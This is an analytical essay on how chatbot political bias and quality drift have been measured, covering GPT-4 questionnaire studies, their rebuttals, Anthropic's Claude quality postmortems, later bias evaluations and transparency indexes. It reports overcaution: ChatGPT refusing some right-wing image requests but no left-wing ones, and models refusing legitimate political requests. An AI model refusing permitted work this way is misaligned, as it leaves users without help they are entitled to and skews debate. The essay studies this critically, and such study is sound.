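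GPT-4 was highly sensitive to the prompt. It directly answered 8% of the same 62 statements when the prompt was open-ended and about 80% when it was given options. Chen and colleagues added a survey to the revised drift paper, in which they gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls and told them to pick the best single option. GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 22.1% in June. A researcher who tested only the March version would have concluded that GPT-4 has opinions on nearly everything.

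GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Running the same version twice changed only 3% to 7% of answers, so most of the difference came from the update. Even when a model answers the questions, the resulting political profile describes only the version tested.

Motoki and colleagues had anticipated a narrower criticism, that the Political Compass is a poor instrument. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath also raised it in the same press briefing, noting that the quiz is not a validated research tool. Motoki's team replied that they did not need the quiz's scoring, because they compared answers to the same statement and only needed statements on which political beliefs make a difference. This is a fair answer about the scoring, but it does not address unstable answers or Armstrong's point that some politicized questions have a correct answer,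 so agreeing with one side may just be accurate. For example, one of the 62 statements is that astrology accurately explains many things.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument has a limit. They showed that the prompt changes how often a model answers, and Fraser showed that it can change which side the model takes. But if many differently worded tests without these flaws all found the same political leaning, that leaning would be worth knowing about, whether or not we call it an opinion.

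They also proposed separating three kinds of bias. A model can have biased word associations, such as linking certain jobs to men or women. These most likely come from pre-training, and only some prompts reveal them. A model can also express opinions when asked, which seem to come from both pre-training and fine-tuning. Finally, it can slant its treatment of political subjects in everyday conversations. They considered this last kind the most important and, in theory, the easiest to fix, through fine-tuning. Questionnaires measure expressed opinions, and a model that declines to give any can still slant its summaries and advice.

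### The press

*Public Choice* published the paper on 17 August 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the media had reported it "unquestioningly." They found no comment from an independent researcher in the Washington Post or Forbes stories, though the Science Media Centre had collected three such comments for journalists.

This criticism was somewhat harsh on the Post. ArnoldIT's *Accidental Bias or a Finger on the Scale?* (2023) quotes a passage near the end of the September version of the Post's article, where the newspaper warned that critics had for years faulted the Political Compass for reducing complex ideas to a simple grid. According to Dartmouth's *Research shows ChatGPT leans toward liberalism* (2023), the Post also quoted the computer scientist Soroush Vosoughi, but on bias in web data rather than on the paper's methods.

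Reporting on the rebuttal was also careless. On 20 August the TechSpot writer midian182 corrected his story, *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses*, by adding "Correction: it doesn't" to the headline, a claim Kapoor and Narayanan had not made.

### The second attempt

The same three researchers, with Rodrigues now publishing as Rangel, tried again with better data. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer a political quiz from the Pew Research Center as an average American would. They compared 19 of its answers, each averaged over 200 rounds, with those of real people in a national Pew survey. The slope between GPT-4's average American and real left-wing Americans was 0.752, compared with 0.447 between real average Americans and the same left-wing Americans. They concluded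 that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one.

The slopes don't establish that. A slope depends on how closely two sets of answers move together and on how widely each is spread. The published R² values (0.538 for GPT-4 and 0.634 for real Americans) imply correlations of 0.73 and 0.80. By correlation, the measure the 2023 paper relied on, the real average American was slightly closer to the left. GPT-4's slope was steeper only because its answers were about 1.8 times as spread out. A likely reason is that a survey average mixes people who disagree, which pulls it toward the middle, while a model playing one typical American can choose the majority answer every time.

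The free-text test is better evidence. GPT-4 wrote short opinion essays on 19 themes from a "general," a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, 20 of each, and a separate language model scored how similar they were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on 4, with 2 ties. The lean varied by theme in a way that a single left-right score would not show. It was furthest left on the size of government and offensive speech, and furthest right on American military supremacy.

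In a third test, the researchers used ChatGPT's website to create images on the same themes. ChatGPT refused to draw three of the themes from a right-wing perspective (two on race and one on the acceptance of transgender people) but none from a left-wing one. It agreed once the researchers asked for a "moderate" right-wing view. This complicates Kapoor and Narayanan's advice that a mainstream chatbot should refuse to give opinions on most political questions, because a chatbot that refuses one side more often is biased. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in 2023 that chatbots might narrow acceptable debate by treating some views as off limits.

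The new paper addresses several of the old objections. Its quiz used real survey answers in place of the model's impersonations of Democrats and Republicans, each prompt asked for only one persona, which rules out Fraser's order effect, and the essay task did not make the model choose from listed options. Other objections still apply, because the quiz questions shared a single prompt, the model wrote the left-wing and right-wing essays used for comparison, and few users ask for an essay from a "general perspective." The researchers used gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version, for both the quiz and the essays. That version had answered nearly every opinion question in tests by Chen and colleagues, while the June version answered fewer.

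Motoki and colleagues do not cite Kapoor and Narayanan. They credit the criticism that people don't use chatbots to fill in questionnaires to *Political compass or spinning arrow?*, a 2024 paper by Röttger and colleagues. By then the criticism was widely accepted. David Rozado and others had published similar findings of a left lean, but the case for bias in the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* no longer rests on questionnaires alone either. The report warns that political tests have calibration biases of their own and that forced choices don't reflect typical use. It combines four methods, one of which compares a model's writing with the language of Republican and Democratic politicians. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that multiple-choice tests cover only "a narrow slice of everyday use."

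Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, compared GPT's answers in the languages of countries with contrasting political attitudes. They traced ideological bias to both the training data and the filtering that companies add afterwards, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's guess about the two sources of expressed opinions. A result obtained in English, as most of these are, may therefore not hold for the same model in another language.

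## How bias and decline show up in ordinary use

Few people ask a chatbot whether 17077 is prime, and even fewer ask it to fill in a table with the opinions of an average Democrat. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to tests based on such requests. They argued that what matters is how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use, and that nobody outside the companies could observe this in 2023.

### When a working prompt stops working

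In rebutting the claim that GPT-4 got worse, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in AI as Normal Technology that a change in behavior can hurt users about as much as a lost capability. People learn by trial and error how to phrase a request so that the model does what they want, and an update can make that phrasing useless. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that it is "little comfort" to these users that the ability still exists and only needs a new prompt. A company that has built the model into its own software is worse off. If its program looks for "yes" in square brackets and the model starts capitalizing the word, the program may fail, with no one there to rephrase the request.

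Welinder and Willison had suspected that people were complaining because they were using the model more and noticing more of its flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that this was the sceptics' favorite explanation and suggested another possible one, that drift had broken prompts that used to work.

OpenAI's answer to developers was to let them stay on a dated version of a model, called a snapshot, because a new version might do some tasks worse. It gave this explanation on 20 July 2023, when it extended support for the March models. It also admitted that its way of evaluating models "isn't perfect" and invited developers to send in tests for the tasks they cared about. The extension did not help people who used ChatGPT itself.

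### Three bugs at Anthropic

A snapshot guarantees stable answers only if nothing else affects them. Two episodes at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed how many other things can affect a model's answers.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic confirmed the decline, said it never lowers quality on purpose, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes the three faults, all of which were in the systems that run the models.

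The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic spread the load made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, the routing was "sticky," so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

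The other two bugs affected how the servers chose each next piece of text. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to text that did not belong. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, another unofficial summary, mentions Thai and Chinese characters in English replies and syntax errors in code. The last bug was in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's programs for those chips. It disrupted the step that narrows the possible continuations to the most likely ones, and affected the smaller model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

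Anthropic's own tests missed all this, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes," as the company says in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A test that scores only the final result can overlook such mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. And since each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

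### Three product changes

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a second round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The servers were not involved, and developers who used the API directly were unaffected.

The first change was deliberate. A setting called effort controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less intelligent and the waits much shorter. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default. Some soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

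The second was a bug. On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it forgot things and repeated itself. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of the sessions where engineers might have caught it. Finding the cause took over a week.

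Finally, on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, used a wider set of tests, and found a 3% drop on one of them. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

A drop that small is hard to detect. If a model passes about half of its tasks, a fall of 3 percentage points between two independent runs can be distinguished from chance only when each run has more than 2,000 tasks. Reusing the same tasks helps, but an ordinary user can't measure such a change by comparing this week's answers with last week's.

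### Whether users were only noticing more flaws

Willison's testimony is useful because he had doubted similar complaints in 2023. After Anthropic's second postmortem, Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems. He often left sessions idle for an hour or more, so the deletion bug applied to the way he worked.

In both Anthropic episodes, users were right about the problems even though the company's tests initially failed to reproduce them. This undermines the inference that users are imagining a decline when a company's tests don't show one. It doesn't show that GPT-4's users were right in 2023. OpenAI is a different company, and since companies write postmortems when they have found a fault, we don't know how many waves of complaints had no cause. Growing familiarity with a model's flaws may well explain some of them.

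The cases also don't fit Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 explanation, which attributed a chatbot's capabilities to pre-training and changes in its behavior to fine-tuning. In Anthropic's cases, the model stayed the same while the servers, settings or software around it changed. Their account of where drift comes from was therefore incomplete, but the distinction between capability and behavior still holds, since Claude could do what it had done before once Anthropic fixed the faults.

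Chen and colleagues looked for drift by comparing two API snapshots, which works well for a change that fine-tuning has built into a version. The same comparison could easily miss an intermittent routing error, and it would have shown nothing in April 2026. A better prompt also wouldn't have helped someone whose messages were going to the wrong server.

The change in default effort comes closest, among these episodes, to the 2023 rumor that OpenAI was sacrificing quality to save computing. Anthropic did not hide the change, and its stated reasons were long waits and users' usage limits. But its assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models is narrower than it sounds, because a company can leave a model unchanged and knowingly set the product to get slightly less out of it.

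### Bias as a property of use

In the slides for their talk of 4 October 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan named three hard problems in evaluating language models. Two of them, prompt sensitivity and construct validity, had come up in the rebuttals. The third is contamination, where the model may have seen the test questions during training. In their example, GPT-4 solved all the coding problems in a set that dated from before 5 September 2021 and none of the newer ones. They said nobody could be sure whether it had memorized answers to the bar exam and the medical licensing exam.

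They then offered a hypothesis: a chatbot's political bias "is not a construct that exists independently of a population of users." One way to make this precise is to write the bias that a group of users encounters as a weighted average:

bias = Σ (share of the group's questions that are about topic *t*) × (slant of the answers on topic *t*)

Suppose a model leans left by one point on free speech and right by one point on military power. If a group asks about free speech 80% of the time and military power the rest, the answers it gets lean left by 0.6 points on average, while a group with those proportions reversed gets answers that lean right by the same amount. In their second paper, Motoki and colleagues found that GPT-4's essays also leaned left on some topics and right on others.

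The formula also shows that the hypothesis would fail if a model leaned left on every topic. Changing the mix of questions would then change the size of the bias but not its direction, and it would be reasonable to call the model left-leaning without knowing who uses it. Measurement would be needed to find out whether real models are like that. The slides present the hypothesis but do not test it.

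Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that researchers need to observe chatbots in natural use. They suggested that researchers build collections of real conversations and that companies publish transparency reports, like the regular reports in which social media companies count harmful posts. They had proposed the reports on 26 June 2023, before either of the disputed papers drew attention, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*. There they asked AI companies to define each kind of harmful output, explain how they detect it, report how often it occurs, and show how well their countermeasures work. Companies could estimate rates from a sample of conversations and use software to pick out the ones that a person needs to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan expected companies to object to the cost, the damage to their reputations and the release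 of data that competitors could use.

### Three later measurements

Since then, researchers have tried to measure political bias in more realistic ways. OpenAI published its method in October 2025, and Anthropic followed a month later with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth asked ordinary people to judge the models' political bias.

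| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Stanford and Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 500 on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | 30 political questions |
| Models | 4, all its own | 6 from 5 companies | 24 from 8 companies |
| Judge | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10,000 people in the US |
| Standard | the company's rules for objectivity | equal treatment of opposite requests | how slanted an answer seems |

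OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader checked for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially the liberal ones. This gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's hypothesis, because it means the same model gives differently biased answers to people who phrase their questions differently.

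OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This is the first figure in the dispute that comes from ordinary use, but the total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of political responses if those made up 1% of traffic, and in 10% of them if they made up 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't report the share of political responses or the sample size. Even if no sampled response were biased, OpenAI would need a random sample of about 30,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%. The company also wrote the standard and used one of its own models to do the grading. Its researchers told Axios, in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured.

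Anthropic tests for political bias without defining a neutral answer. It gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as essays defending Republican and Democratic health policy, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs in a check, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the grading is consistent, though two models can also make the same mistakes.

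I would not read much into the ranking. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can matter appreciably. The test also mostly covers American politics and looks only at single replies, and the score doesn't show which side a model favored.

People saw more slant than the companies' graders did. On 18 of the 30 questions in the Stanford and Dartmouth study, both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. They perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, respondents could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

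xAI's Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's test, and the results may not conflict even apart from the difference in model versions. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when someone asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that question by calling for abolition, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted and more trustworthy. But as Harrison reports, Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or be correct and seem biased.

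Each of these studies covers only part of what Kapoor and Narayanan asked for. The survey used real readers, but researchers chose most of its questions. OpenAI sampled questions from real traffic and used a model to judge the answers. None of the three studies measured whether talking to a chatbot shifts anyone's political views, which was the reason Kapoor and Narayanan gave for worrying about bias.

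### Whether chatbots should decline to give opinions

Kapoor and Narayanan thought that chatbots should never express personal opinions, and that refusing to do so on most political questions was a reasonable policy for a mainstream product. OpenAI now counts needless political refusals as a form of bias, which looks like the opposite view.

Most of the disagreement comes from the word "refusal." When Kapoor and Narayanan counted refusals for AI as Normal Technology, they included replies that set out different viewpoints without choosing one. OpenAI's grader would reward such a reply. It penalizes a model for refusing to discuss the subject and, separately, for stating a political opinion as its own, so OpenAI agrees with the rebuttal on personal opinions. Anthropic similarly trains Claude to discuss controversial subjects without taking sides and counts refusals against a model. In its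 test, Claude refused 3% to 5% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that a chatbot trained to decline opinions might start refusing innocent questions.

In a comment under their post, a reader raised a harder objection, arguing that a model can withhold its opinion and still slant its analysis, much as a news organization can. The reader also asked whether a chatbot should decline to say how well Covid vaccines work now that the subject is political. The reader is right on both points. No rule about opinions can settle which politicized questions have a factual answer, and a policy of neutrality does the most damage on the questions that do.

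### What outsiders can see now

In VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*, an interview about the book he wrote with Narayanan, Kapoor put information about how people use AI at the top of his list of demands and said that companies provided "absolutely nothing." He has since helped measure what companies disclose, as one of four equal contributors to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Narayanan on the advisory board. The December 2025 edition was still the newest on Kapoor's website in November 2026.

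The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues call this a deterioration, but they changed the test between the two years. They kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged and deliberately made several others stricter, so part of the fall may come from the new questions, a problem that also came up with the drift paper. The better evidence for a decline is that only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, and that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed earlier.

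There has been some progress on drift. Willison complained in 2023 that OpenAI published no release notes, but by 2025 all 13 companies kept a public log of changes to their models. But a company can't log a bug it hasn't found, so a log would not have helped Claude's users in August 2025.

Companies disclose much less about usage. The index has five items on usage: where companies have usage data, how much people use the model, what they use it for, where they live, and how long the company keeps their data. The average score was 25%. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, met all five and IBM met four, but far fewer people use their models than use ChatGPT. Anthropic met three. Google, Meta, xAI and three others met none.

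OpenAI met one of the five items, which must have been the one on how long the company keeps data, judging by Wan and colleagues' comparison with Anthropic. By the index's count, then, OpenAI disclosed nothing adequate about how much people used its flagship model or what they asked. A company that met all five items would still fall short of the reports that Kapoor and Narayanan proposed, because none of the items covers how often answers are harmful or biased. OpenAI's estimate of 0.01% does cover political bias, but outsiders cannot check it without the sampled conversations.
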